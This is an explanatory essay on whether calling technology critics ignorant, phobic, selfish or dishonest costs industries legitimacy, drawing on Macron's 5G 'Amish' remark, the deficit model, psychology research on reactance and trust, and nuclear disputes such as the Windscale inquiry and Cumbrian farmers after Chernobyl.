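# Does Dismissing Critics Cost a Technology Its Legitimacy? Evidence from Nuclear Power, GM Crops, Vaccines, Wind Farms and AI

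## The claim, the terms, and what would count as evidence

Dismissive framing means blaming opposition to a technology on a defect in its opponents, such as ignorance, irrational fear, selfishness or bad faith, instead of answering their objections. For example, on 13 September 2020, nearly 70 left-wing politicians and environmentalists called for a moratorium on 5G mobile networks. According to AFP's *French President Macron defends 5G technology* (2020), French President Emmanuel Macron answered the next day that France would go ahead despite people who preferred "the Amish model" and "going back to the oil lamp". The Amish are an American religious community that avoids much modern technology.

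Macron's critics had given reasons. A citizens' convention on climate that Macron had set up wanted to postpone 5G until its environmental impact had been assessed. A written question to the government from the deputy François Ruffin, *La 5G coûte que coûte, au mépris de la démocratie ?*, put the convention's vote for a moratorium at 98%. Another deputy, Clémentine Autain, quoted the president of the operator Bouygues Telecom, who had told the Senate that 5G would increase the operators' energy use. In the Assemblée nationale's record, *Déploiement de la 5G*, Autain accuses Macron of closing the debate with arrogance and contempt. Les Amis de la Terre, the French Friends of the Earth, adopted the insult, renaming its Twitter account "Les Amish de la Terre" and calling a protest with oil lamps outside the presidential palace, The Connexion reported.

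Industry leaders, officials and scientists have described critics in similar terms in disputes over nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops, vaccines, wind farms and now artificial intelligence. Many people who study these disputes suspect that the habit is expensive. Their claim has three links, and any of them can fail:

- The description reaches opponents, or bystanders, meaning people without a settled view who watch the dispute.
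- Opponents harden (they become more certain, more active or less open to compromise), or bystanders lose trust.
- The industry later pays in permits, laws, sales or staff.

In the French case only the contact is certain, since the activists had heard the joke and were using it by the next day. It is hard to tell whether the joke hardened them, because they had wanted a moratorium before Macron spoke. Siliconeer's *French govt on defensive after Macron's 5G 'Amish' jibe* quotes the head of the French Greens, who said the issue was whether one could believe "when someone gives their word", because Macron had promised a debate on 5G. A broken promise might have angered the Greens just as much without the joke. As for the cost, the city of Lille did declare a moratorium, but The Connexion's *Lille issues moratorium on controversial 5G technology pending 2021 Anses report* links it to a forthcoming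 study by a national health agency, and French operators opened their 5G networks before the end of 2020 anyway.

### Four kinds of dismissal

William Hallman, who studies public opinion on food at Rutgers University, offered an explanation for these descriptions at a workshop that produced the National Research Council's *Public Engagement on Genetically Modified Organisms* (2015). He said that people overestimate how widely others share their beliefs, and that when they meet someone who disagrees, they question that person's competence or motives. Scientists may be especially prone to this, because scientific method rests on the idea that people who see the same data and methods should reach the same conclusion.

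People who doubt critics' competence call them ignorant or irrational. J. H. Fremlin, in a 1985 book on the risks of power production, attributed public worry about energy supplies to "ignorance fed with well-meant misinformation" (reprinted in Nerlich 2017, *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*). The charge of irrationality goes further because it implies that facts would not help, and the word "phobia" presents the irrationality as a medical condition. Hallman often heard scientific colleagues say that the public was "certainly just irrational", and disagreed. Macron's joke also fits this charge, since it implied that critics were attached to the past rather than uninformed.

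The charges of selfishness and bad faith concern critics' motives. People accused of selfishness are usually called NIMBYs ("not in my back yard"), meaning that they accept a facility in general but refuse it near home. Americans who oppose data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, are now called NIMBYs. In NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, thinks the label is too narrow for them and also points to fears about jobs and human survival, and to a feeling of lost control. Accusing opponents of bad faith means claiming that they do not believe their own objection or are hiding their real aim. Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, recalls that when Europeans rejected GM crops, scientists suspected ignorance "or even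 worse, deliberate anti-science".

Each diagnosis suggests a different remedy. A company that thinks its critics are ignorant will send them leaflets. If it thinks they are frightened, it will wait for them to calm down. If it thinks they are selfish neighbours, it will buy them off or overrule them, and if it thinks they are dishonest, it will refuse to negotiate. If the diagnosis is wrong, the company wastes its effort even when nobody takes offence. That loss is separate from any harm the insult does, but the two are easy to confuse.

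### Accurate or wise

Arguments about dismissive framing often slide between two questions: whether a description is accurate, and whether using it is wise.

Accuracy is complicated because opponents may know little and still object for other reasons. Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University and the best-known critic of the ignorance explanation, took for granted that the public lacked knowledge, as everyone does about most things, scientists included. He rejected using that lack of knowledge to explain opposition. There is evidence for both points. In a survey of 1,148 American adults, Hallman and colleagues found that nearly 70% did not know whether common internet claims about GM organisms were true. Dan Kahan of Yale University described data on climate change in which concern rose with scientific literacy among liberals and fell among conservatives.

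Whether it is wise to describe critics dismissively depends on how the people who hear the description react. It can enrage them even if it is true, and it can work even if it is false, provided bystanders believe it and keep away from the critics. For instance, the health fears about 5G had little support, since French agencies measured exposure at 50 to 1,000 times below the recommended limits. Some of the critics were therefore wrong, but we can't conclude from this that laughing at them helped. Nor would proof that ridicule had backfired show that the critics were right.

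### The deficit model

The charge of ignorance rests on what its critics call the deficit model, the assumption that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge, so that information will win them over. *The Deficit Model and the Forgotten Moral Values* divides the model into four steps: the public holds negative attitudes, the public knows less than scientists do, this ignorance is the main or only cause of the attitudes, and education can therefore change them. These steps rest on the assumption that opposition needs explaining and support does not.

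Someone can hold this theory without dismissing people. An engineer who corrects a false claim about radiation with the right figure has answered the objection. The problem arises when the engineer gives that figure in reply to a different objection, such as who will look after the waste. Wynne dates the first explicit statements of the theory to the nuclear disputes of the 1970s, when experts began to separate "real" from "perceived" risk. They pointed out that routine emissions from a plant were less likely to kill anyone than driving or cycling. Opponents could accept that and still worry about accumulating waste, uranium mining, nuclear weapons or civil liberties, none of which the comparison covered.

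Critics usually trace the official use of the deficit model to *The Public Understanding of Science*, a 1985 report from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. The group that wrote it, led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer, thought that hostility or indifference to science weakened British industry. They also noted that some people seemed to demand nuclear plants free from all risk, and attributed much of this to poor knowledge of comparative risks. Yet they warned that wider understanding would "not automatically lead to a consensus", and told scientists to explain themselves without condescending. Nerlich reread the report in 2017 and found neither the deficit model nor any denigration of the public. Nerlich is right that the report doesn't denigrate the public, but too generous about the deficit model, because the passage on absolute safety attributes a public attitude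 largely to missing knowledge, even though it also mentions beliefs about the power of large organisations.

Survey results then seemed to confirm the deficit. Jane Gregory, writing for the science news site SciDev.Net, recalls that over a third of respondents believed the Sun circled the Earth, and 46% did not know whether DNA had to do with stars, rocks, computers or living things. The name "deficit model" came from opponents of the idea. Wynne used it to attack the idea in a draft paper for a workshop at Lancaster in May 1988.

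Official opinion turned against the model in 2000, after BSE, or mad cow disease, had shaken British confidence in scientific advice to government. The science committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament, abandoned it in a report on science and society. By Wynne's account, the committee also suggested that mistrust might come from resentment at institutions that had dismissed people's other legitimate concerns. This is an early official version of the claim that dismissal reduces trust, though the committee raised it as a possibility. Later that year, the minister for science and the director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, called the model "less relevant today" in their foreword to *Science and the Public* (2000), a report by the Office of Science and Technology and the Wellcome Trust.

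Wynne doubts that much had changed. He argues that institutions stopped faulting the public for not knowing scientific facts and began faulting it for not trusting scientists' motives, not understanding that science cannot promise zero risk, and not appreciating the benefits. Twenty years after the Lords report, experts were still complaining that universities and scientists ignored its advice, according to Research Professional News' *Twenty years after influential Lords report*. The Royal Society returned to Bodmer's subject in 2026 and described a shift to two-way dialogue, but admitted that many of the problems of 1985 still felt relevant.

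The model's critics can also go too far. David Goldston of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, warned the 2015 workshop not to "overcorrect", because facts do matter in political disputes, though nobody knows in advance which ones will. Knowledge may well have some effect of its own on attitudes, alongside values and trust, but the weak part of the model is its claim that ignorance is the main cause of opposition.

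### Legitimacy and how to measure it

An industry that dismisses its critics supposedly loses legitimacy, the general belief that its activity is proper and acceptable. In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman wrote the definition that most later researchers have followed and divided legitimacy into three types.

Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest. People accept a plant because it brings them jobs, cheap power or tax revenue, and this could be measured by sales, signed land leases, or surveys asking whether people expect to gain. Moral legitimacy rests on the judgment that the activity is right. Evidence about it includes referendums, votes on moratoria, and survey questions about what is acceptable. The third type, which Suchman called cognitive, exists when people take something for granted and have stopped asking whether it should exist. Hardly anyone, for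 example, has an opinion on whether towns should have electricity substations. The best sign of cognitive legitimacy is the absence of dispute, such as when officials grant permits without a contested hearing, and this legitimacy disappears once there is a public quarrel, even a polite one.

The types of legitimacy can change independently. Someone may think an industry is arrogant and still buy from it, so steady sales do not rule out a loss of moral legitimacy.

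Researchers mostly measure legitimacy through news coverage, accreditation bodies and surveys. Etter, Colleoni and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Organizational Legitimacy in Social Media*, proposed adding the judgments that ordinary people post online. Every source has a bias. For example, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* that 90% of public comments on data centres across hundreds of local government meetings were negative. That figure covers only people who turned up, and residents who are content with a data centre seldom attend to say so.

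Legitimacy seems to have material value, at least for single organisations. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, cites studies in which legitimacy helped Toronto charities and American hospitals survive. It also cites a study of companies accused of using sweatshop labour, in which highly defensive replies slowed the companies' recovery with the general public, as measured by media reports. Defensiveness is close to dismissal but not the same, since a company can deny an accusation without belittling the accuser.

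### Rival explanations

An industry that insulted its critics may later lose permits or customers for some other reason, so every case has to be checked against the same list of alternative explanations.

- Accidents and scandals. The Lords committee began from BSE, which had "rocked" confidence, in the words that Down To Earth's *Demystifying science* quotes.
- Cost. A utility that cancels a reactor because of its price leaves the same empty site as one that gives in to protesters.
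- Unfair sharing of benefits. Neighbours may bear the noise, the traffic and the demand for water while the profits go elsewhere.
- Earlier distrust. Wynne calls it a "creation myth" that the British trusted scientists until BSE, and points to many earlier examples of mistrust. An insult may land on people who had stopped listening years before.
- Party identity. Kahan's experiments found that people tended to regard a scientist as an expert when the scientist's position suited their own cultural outlook. Opposition may follow political allegiance whatever the industry says.
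- Reverse causation. Strong opposition provokes contempt. Macron made his joke the day after the call for a moratorium, and Fremlin wrote after more than a decade of protest against nuclear power.

Reverse causation is the hardest of these to rule out because it produces the same pattern the claim predicts, with the most contempt where there is the most opposition.

### What each kind of evidence can show

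Psychological theory gives reasons why contempt might or might not harden people, but not the size of the effect in a real dispute. Archives can show who said what and when, and so whether the contempt came before or after the opposition, but not what opponents would have done without the insult. Historical cases are also a biased sample, because people retell the insults that came before an industry's defeat and nobody keeps a list of the insults after which nothing happened.

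Interviews are the best way to find out whether a remark reached people and how they understood it. They are weaker evidence of cause, because someone who opposed a wind farm because it would spoil the view may sincerely say years later that the developer's arrogance was the deciding reason.

Surveys can measure how many people feel looked down on and whether those people also oppose the technology. A single survey can't show whether feeling looked down on causes opposition, because people who already dislike an industry will hear more contempt in what it says. Interviewing the same people repeatedly helps. Wording also strongly affects the answers. Bodmer's group compared two American polls from the early 1980s. In one, 74% thought that the benefits of scientific research had outweighed the harm, while in the other, 56% agreed that science and technology "do as much harm as good".

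Experiments address the question of which way the causation runs. Researchers randomly assign people to read a message with or without the insult, so any average difference in their reactions beyond chance comes from the wording. But reading a paragraph from a stranger is a poor substitute for living beside a power station for twenty years, and these experiments usually measure attitudes minutes later, not whether a project gets a permit.

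Natural experiments, in which a real event changes conditions for some people and not others, can link behaviour to its consequences outside the laboratory. They are rare, and the event usually changes more than the tone taken towards critics. Cases where an industry changed its approach have the same problem, because a company that stops insulting its critics tends to start consulting them, paying them or making concessions at about the same time.

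So the cleanest evidence covers how people react to words, while the evidence on laws and permits comes from histories in which several of the rival explanations also applied. The strongest support for the claim would be cases in which opposition grew after the contempt, and grew more among people who had heard it than among similar people who had not. The claim would be weaker if opposition grew equally in both groups, if bystanders sided with the person who made the insults, or if industries that dropped the contempt and changed nothing else did no better.

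## Why contempt might harden opposition, and why it might not

Most of the theory relevant to dismissive framing comes from research on other subjects, such as health warnings, workplace quarrels, ethnic minorities or mobile phone masts. Applying each idea to an industry and its critics therefore requires an extra inference, which is often the weakest step in the argument.

### Reactance

In 1966 the American psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance, the urge to resist when one feels pushed. Reactance starts with a person who believes they are free to think or do something. When somebody threatens that freedom, for instance by telling them they must accept a phone mast, the person gets angry, thinks of objections at more or less the same time, and looks for a way to get the freedom back. They may hold their opinion more firmly than before. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*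 lists aggression, arguing back and disparaging the source of the message as other common responses.

People without a firm opinion can also react this way. The review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists the freedom to change one's mind and the freedom not to take a position among the things people defend. Someone who has not decided about GM food may resent a scientist who rushes them.

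But an official who calls people ignorant is not ordering them to change their minds, so the theory must also assume that people hear the insult as pressure to abandon their view because no sensible person could hold it. Some support for this assumption comes from Kim, Levine and Allen (2017), who found that personal insults produced the same mixture of anger and negative thoughts as threats to freedom.

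The effects of threatening language look modest. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (Shi and Li, 2025) combined 33 studies and found a correlation of 0.21 between threatening language and anger, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Angrier people tended to be less persuaded, with a correlation of −0.23. If threatening language affected persuasion only through anger, multiplying these figures would give a correlation of about −0.05 between the two, which only a large study could detect. Findings on reactance and persuasion have also been inconsistent, which is why *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages. These figures also don't show whether people who hear the same insult for decades get angrier each time or get used to it.

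### Respect as a sign of standing

The psychologists E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed the group-value model in 1988 to explain why people care so much about how authorities treat them, even when the treatment doesn't change the decision. People get part of their sense of worth from the groups they belong to, and they judge their standing in a group by how its representatives treat them. They take polite and unbiased treatment as a sign that they are full members, and rude treatment as a sign that they are marginal. So rudeness should hurt much more when it comes from an authority of one's own group than when it comes from an outsider.

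Smith, Tyler and colleagues (1998), in *The Self-Relevant Implications of the Group-Value Model*, tested this on students at the University of California, Berkeley. In one experiment, 117 students took a test and had it marked by someone who appeared to come from either Berkeley or its rival Stanford. The grader either marked it carefully or said "I don't have time for this" and glanced at the first page. When the grader appeared to be from Berkeley, rudeness lowered how respected the students felt by others from 5.36 to 4.64 on a seven-point scale. When the grader appeared to be from Stanford, rudeness made no significant difference.

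In another experiment, students did simulated office tasks for a supervisor who either answered their emails politely or refused to read them. Students who received low scores felt less respected when a Berkeley supervisor was rude than when one was polite (5.25 against 5.85), but more respected when a Stanford supervisor was rude (6.30 against 5.41). Smith and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested tentatively that people find it easier to discount an outsider's bad behaviour.

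If this carries over to technology disputes, a company's contempt may do little to the self-respect of campaigners who already see the company as an adversary. The same words should hurt more from a president or a health minister, who claims to represent everyone, and the effect could be larger if the audience did not expect them (expectancy violation). However, contempt that doesn't change how respected people feel can still reduce their goodwill. In the grading experiment, students still thought worse of the rude Stanford grader than of the polite one.

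The model also suggests that politeness mainly wins over people who already identify with the institution. In *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns*, Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) surveyed employees who had clashed with a supervisor of a different ethnic background. Among employees who identified strongly with the organisation, good treatment predicted acceptance of the supervisor's decision about twice as strongly as a favourable outcome did. Among those who identified with their ethnic group and only weakly with the organisation, the outcome was a far stronger predictor than treatment (a standardised coefficient of 0.71, against 0.11). Only 29% of recipients returned the survey, and the direction of cause is uncertain, because fair treatment may itself have led people to identify with the organisation. But the pattern implies that activists who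 have given up on an institution will judge it by what it does, whatever its tone.

### A shared insult

Contempt might also turn scattered critics into a group. In 1999 Branscombe, Schmitt and Harvey proposed the rejection-identification model, in which members of a minority who feel rejected by outsiders identify more strongly with one another. *A longitudinal investigation of the rejection-identification hypothesis* (Ramos, Cassidy and colleagues, 2012) lists several studies that support the model. *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action*, which combined 182 effects, reports that a sense of injustice, a belief that the group can succeed and identification with the group each have a medium-sized effect on collective action. An insult could both create a sense of injustice and strengthen identification with the group.

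Opponents can adopt the insult, as the French Friends of the Earth did with "Amish". *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* reports ten experiments in which people who applied a derogatory term for their group to themselves felt more powerful, and observers saw them as more powerful. But people were more willing to do this when their group already had power. A national campaign can turn an insult into a slogan, but a lone doubter in a village may just stop voicing doubts. The rejection studies have a related limit, since minorities are already groups before anyone rejects them, while the neighbours of a planned wind farm may have nothing else in common.

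### Trust, and defending oneself too loudly

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, a claim known as the asymmetry principle. His evidence was that negative events at nuclear plants affected people's reported trust much more than positive ones did. He attributed disputes over risk to distrust rather than to public ignorance or irrationality, and thought American democracy and powerful social and technological changes made that distrust worse. If an insult counts as a negative event, an industry would need many positive events to make up for it.

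Later research narrowed the claim. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that people who already distrusted the nuclear or food industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news, so their distrust persisted. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about GM food. Those clearly for or against it interpreted events to fit their views, but bad news still had more effect than good on people in the middle. By this reasoning, an insult does the most damage among undecided people. The evidence on cause is thin, though. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, notes that most research on trust and hazards consists of surveys, and that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people asked.

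An industry can also lose legitimacy by trying to defend it. Ashforth and Gibbs (1990), in *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation*, warned organisations against "protesting too much". Clumsy organisations seem heavy-handed or insensitive, nervous ones seem dogmatic, intolerant or evasive, and overacting ones exaggerate their legitimacy or overreact to their faults. A company that calls its critics phobic would probably look nervous. Bystanders who had never thought about the company wonder why it is so defensive, their doubts provoke another outburst, and the company ends up with less legitimacy than it started with.

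This argument is theoretical and hard to refute, because a company can look evasive if it stays silent and defensive if it speaks. Its one usable prediction is that contempt should do the most harm when people already doubt the industry. A company that apologises for every small fault is also overacting, so the argument doesn't simply favour humility.

### What dismissal discards

Contempt can make a company miss useful information as well as choose the wrong remedy. An engineer who decides that opponents are irrational stops checking what they say and misses anything they have right. Brian Wynne described an example from Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident reached the hills. Government scientists fenced sheep into plots to test a treatment for contaminated soil. Farmers warned that hill sheep would do badly in pens. The scientists ignored them,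 then abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

Critics may also be right about which questions matter, as with the worries about nuclear power that comparisons with driving ignored. Anita Makri, writing in the science magazine Undark, draws two more questions from Slovic's work: whether the danger is spread fairly and what it means for future generations. Makri does not conclude that the public is more correct than the experts, and warns that interest groups can exploit openness to such concerns to sow doubt. Nobody can investigate every objection, but an industry that filters objections by the kind of person making them, instead of by their content, will probably keep being surprised by problems its critics named early on.

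Someone can also object to contempt without claiming that it harms the industry. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the British philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the idea of testimonial injustice, which occurs when a hearer's prejudice leads them to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her main example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which disbelieves a Black man because of his race. The jury wrongs him as someone who knows things and can tell others, apart from any practical harm he suffers. So dismissing a critic can be wrong even if the project goes ahead, nobody protests and the critic loses nothing else.

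A regulator who examines a critic's claim about radiation and rejects it does the critic no injustice in Fricker's sense, even if the rejection is an honest mistake. Fricker's central cases involve prejudice about race, sex or class, and most opponents of a technology are not a group of that kind. But Fricker also allows for narrower prejudices, such as that of journal referees who are biased against a research method. An official who classes a letter as phobic before reading it comes close to this narrower kind of prejudice.

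### Why contempt might work

People look to others to learn which opinions they can safely express. Suppose a man half shares a campaigner's doubts, hears everyone laugh at her, and keeps quiet to avoid the same treatment. Suppose other doubters do likewise, and each concludes that hardly anyone agrees. Ridicule would then enforce a norm even if the campaigner never changed her mind. Leslie Janes and James Olson reported in *Jeer Pressure* (2000) that people who had watched someone ridicule another person afterwards conformed more to other people's opinions.

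Ridicule can silence critics only if they are in a minority, or at least seem to be. In Britain, Poortinga and Pidgeon found opinion on GM food leaning towards opposition, so a company that mocked objectors would have been mocking much of its audience. Critics who are embarrassed into silence may also remain opposed, and can still avoid the product or vote for a ban in private.

Whether people find the joke funny also matters. *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, an experiment on humour in persuasive messages, reports less reactance among people who found the jokes funnier, though humour could also raise reactance in other ways. The result is only suggestive here because the jokes did not ridicule opponents. Still, it fits a dispute in which bystanders enjoy a remark that infuriates its target.

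Contempt can also rally supporters. They too act together more readily when they identify with a group, and a common opponent gives them that group identity. Macron made his Amish joke to an audience of technology entrepreneurs, who had reason to welcome a promise that the government would not give way. But the same joke could embarrass supporters who have doubts of their own, including an industry's engineers.

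### Why concessions might alarm people

An industry that answers its critics respectfully may offer them precautions, such as keeping a technology away from schools, and people may take these as a sign that the danger is real.

*The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) tested this with 246 people at the University of Innsbruck. Everyone read about the debate over "electrosmog", the electromagnetic fields from phones and masts, and that an international commission considered the existing limits adequate. Some also read about one of three precautions: keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping masts away from places such as schools and hospitals, or adopting the tenfold stricter limits that Switzerland applied in some areas. Readers of each precaution felt more threatened on average than people who read only the basic text, although the difference for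 keeping exposure as low as possible fell just short of statistical significance. In a second experiment, with 84 people, adding a sentence about involving residents in choosing mast sites reduced trust that the authorities were protecting public health. A follow-up, *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, again found more concern and no gain in trust.

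This challenges the idea that concessions calm people, but it is not evidence that contempt works. The effects were small, and the comparison group read a calm reassurance, which is neither a concession nor contempt. The participants were mostly young, and in the second experiment they read one sentence about consultation without being consulted. Poortinga and Pidgeon's respondents, by contrast, treated public consultation and the labelling of GM products as important conditions for trusting regulation. Both findings can be true, because people may want a precaution and still find it alarming. If the danger is real, greater concern is the right response.

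### Predictions

Both sides can accept that contempt will not win over committed opponents. They disagree more about its effect on bystanders and on hesitant people, who have doubts and a decision of their own to make, such as whether to buy a product or sign a lease.

| Group | If contempt backfires | If contempt is harmless or works | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed opponents | The insult angers and unites them, and they protest more | They expected nothing better and care about outcomes, so little changes | Protests and membership before and after the remark |
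| Hesitant people | They resist the pressure and trust the industry less | They drop their doubts to avoid ridicule, whereas a concession would have alarmed them | What they do in private, as well as what they say |
| Bystanders | They find the industry arrogant or nervous and begin to ask questions | They conclude that the critics are cranks and stop listening | Trust in the industry and in its critics, among people who heard the remark and people who did not |
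| Supporters | Those with private doubts feel embarrassed and drift away | They close ranks and campaign harder | Donations, lobbying and staff departures |

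## Nuclear power: critics described as phobic

Nuclear power has the longest record for checking these predictions. Experts also came closer to treating opposition as an illness in this dispute than in the others, and they started before there was much opposition.

### From anxiety to phobia

In 1958 the World Health Organization (WHO) published the findings of specialists in psychiatry, radiation medicine, public health, anthropology and science journalism who had studied how people felt about atomic energy, partly through newspaper comments and letters to atomic agencies. According to an editorial in the South African Medical Journal, *Mental Health Aspects of the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1959), the specialists expected widespread anxiety because many people would struggle to separate power stations from bombs in their minds.

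The specialists took the physical dangers of radiation seriously and did not call this anxiety foolish. They thought atomic energy could help or harm mental health, depending on how much attention planners paid to "the human factor". But their method meant treating a letter to an atomic agency as evidence about the writer's emotions.

Zwigenberg's *Healing a Sick World* (2018) found that psychiatrists at first tried to help society adjust to the atom, but that by the 1960s some were resisting attempts to make the bomb and nuclear energy seem normal. The search for psychological explanations of the controversy continued, and in 1976 Philip Pahner, a psychiatrist on a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), published *A Psychological Perspective of the Nuclear Energy Controversy*.

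The word "phobia" came into the American debate largely through Robert DuPont, a psychiatrist who treated people afraid of lifts and flying. In *Dr. Robert DuPont*, an interview with the documentary series Frontline, he recalled that a journalist had asked him to watch 11 years of television news about nuclear power. He watched 13 hours of tape and concluded that the coverage was "a fear story" about disasters that nearly happened or could happen. Between about 1980 and 1985 he visited nuclear plants and spoke to public groups. When the interviewer asked whether he regarded nuclear fear as a mass pathology, he agreed.

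*Nuclear fear a phobia* (1984), in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, reported that the US Energy Department had agreed to pay DuPont $85,000 to see whether fear of nuclear power could be overcome. DuPont told the newspaper that the fear was "widespread, irrational, and aggressively exploited by the political opposition". He had held such views for several years, so the contract probably did not produce them, but it shows that the department was willing to spend money on reducing people's fear.

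DuPont accused the public of a phobia, and he also accused campaigners of bad faith, telling Frontline that they "really aren't anti-nuclear" but opposed technology, big business and big government. But he also defended nuclear power by citing the industry's safety record and the pollution from coal, and he thought utilities had done a "crummy job" of public relations and kept people out of the plants.

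He said that telling patients lifts don't crash seldom cures their phobia, whereas riding in lifts does. He therefore wanted the public to tour nuclear plants, starting with children, and would have built the plants in the middle of big cities.

### Symptoms or reasons

DuPont gave four causes for the fear. People worry more about one catastrophe than about many scattered deaths, more about risks that someone else controls, more about unfamiliar things, and more about things they don't think they need.

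Slovic arrived at a similar list by asking people to rate hazards, and summarised the results in 1987. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it twentieth, and their ratings closely followed the expected number of deaths a year. Ordinary people could roughly estimate those deaths when asked, but they also considered dread, the potential for catastrophe, lack of control, the threat to future generations and whether the benefits and dangers were shared unfairly. The review *Cultural Theory and Risk* also gives dread and controllability as examples of what shapes how people rank risks.

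DuPont and Slovic largely agreed about what frightened people. DuPont treated these factors as symptoms, while Slovic thought many of them were reasonable concerns that a death count leaves out. Slovic has the better case on control and fairness, because people can mind a risk more when a company imposes it without being wrong about how many deaths it causes. DuPont has the better case on familiarity, because a danger doesn't shrink when people get used to it. His example was smoking, which 55 million Americans continued although they knew it could kill them.

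### The Windscale inquiry

Britain's best-known nuclear hearing was courteous. For 100 days in 1977 a judge, Mr Justice Parker, heard evidence on whether British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL) should build a plant at Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast, to reprocess used reactor fuel. Objectors took 40 of those days and called 84 witnesses, while BNFL took 30 days and called 17. Friends of the Earth's barrister thanked the tribunal for its "patience and care". These details come from *After Parker* (1978), a sympathetic account by Greenhalgh, a former director of the British Nuclear Forum.

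Brian Wynne took part on the other side, for a group called Network for Nuclear Concern, and later wrote the classic critical account, *Rationality and Ritual*. It argues that such hearings are partly ceremonies, whose organisers settle the rules and scope of the debate beforehand. *Science and Law as Conflict-Resolving Institutions* (Wynne, 1983) gives examples. Parker repeatedly told objectors that they were indulging in "mere argument" instead of finding facts. Some objectors argued that the official bodies controlling nuclear power employed many people from the industry and faced no competing research, so even honest staff would tend to interpret uncertain evidence in the industry's favour. Parker replied that he had no doubt about the integrity of the people concerned and that the attacks on them had at times reached "a level of absurdity", although hardly any objector had questioned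 anyone's integrity.

Another exchange concerned Ravenglass, an estuary near the plant's discharge pipe. Objectors asked a government scientist whether anyone had ever taken certain measurements there, and the scientist said no. They wanted to show that research was inadequate, but Parker took them to be alleging dangerous contamination, adjourned the inquiry and ordered measurements. The results were well below official limits, and the objectors then faced accusations of scaremongering.

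Greenhalgh counts Parker's insistence on measurement among the inquiry's successes. When an objector suggested that tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, had contaminated lakes that supplied Manchester, Parker had the water tested. A person would have had to drink at least 10,000 litres a day to reach the international limit. Testing was a proper response because the objector had made a claim about contamination, whereas measurement at Ravenglass addressed a question that nobody had asked.

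Parker recommended the plant, and the House of Commons approved it by 224 votes to 80. Friends of the Earth now called him "insufferably patronizing", and 17 of the objectors' witnesses complained in *The Times* that he had misunderstood, distorted or ignored their evidence. The *New Ecologist* magazine urged opponents to boycott the next nuclear inquiry and turn to non-violent civil disobedience.

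This looks like hardening, but the objectors had also just lost. One MP, Arthur Palmer, suspected that they would have praised Parker's "upright judgement" if he had ruled for them, and the barrister's warm thanks before the verdict give that suspicion some support. Greenhalgh believed that the inquiry had calmed the wider public, though he admitted this was subjective, and if he was right, bystanders grew calmer while committed opponents became more hostile.

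### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Nine years later, fallout from Chernobyl reached the hills around the same plant, by then usually called Sellafield. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) drew on long interviews with the sheep farmers there.

Thunderstorms in May 1986 washed radioactive caesium onto the uplands. Scientists and political leaders said the effects would be negligible, but on 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria. Scientists said the ban would last about three weeks. Farmers could manage a three-week ban, since few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. After three weeks the government extended the ban indefinitely, though over a smaller area.

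Hill farmers have to sell their lambs in late summer and autumn, before the valley grass runs out. The government therefore let them sell contaminated lambs if they were marked, but the mark made prices collapse. Lowland farmers bought the lambs cheaply, kept them until the caesium had cleared and sold them at a profit. Scientists expected contamination to fall soon and advised the hill farmers to wait. It didn't, and farmers who took the advice lost their compensation because they hadn't sold in time.

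The scientists had based their prediction on studies of alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants can't absorb it. But the Cumbrian fells are acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so it kept passing from the soil into the grass and then into the lambs. Scientists took about two years to work this out. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had warned the government at the time, and that its advisers, who thought in terms of physics, had ignored them. About 150 farms in Cumbria were still under restrictions when Wynne wrote.

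Farmers knew things that the scientists did not think to ask about. They correctly predicted that the fencing experiment would fail. When officials told them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley pasture for longer, they knew that the lambs would strip it "to a desert in days" and damage the next year's breeding. One official expected contamination to fall once the sheep were eating imported feed such as straw, but no farmer had ever seen a sheep eat straw. Farmers also watched the monitoring. On one farm, 13 or 14 sheep failed the test, and the official retested them until only three failed.

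The remaining restricted area formed a crescent close to Sellafield, and many farmers suspected that the caesium came from the plant. Scientists replied that its isotopic "fingerprint" pointed to Chernobyl. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old material from Sellafield should contain about ten times as much caesium-137 as caesium-134, and fresh fallout from Chernobyl only about twice as much. The scientists presented this distinction as clear-cut, but later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and that the rest came from sources such as weapons tests and a 1957 reactor fire at Windscale.

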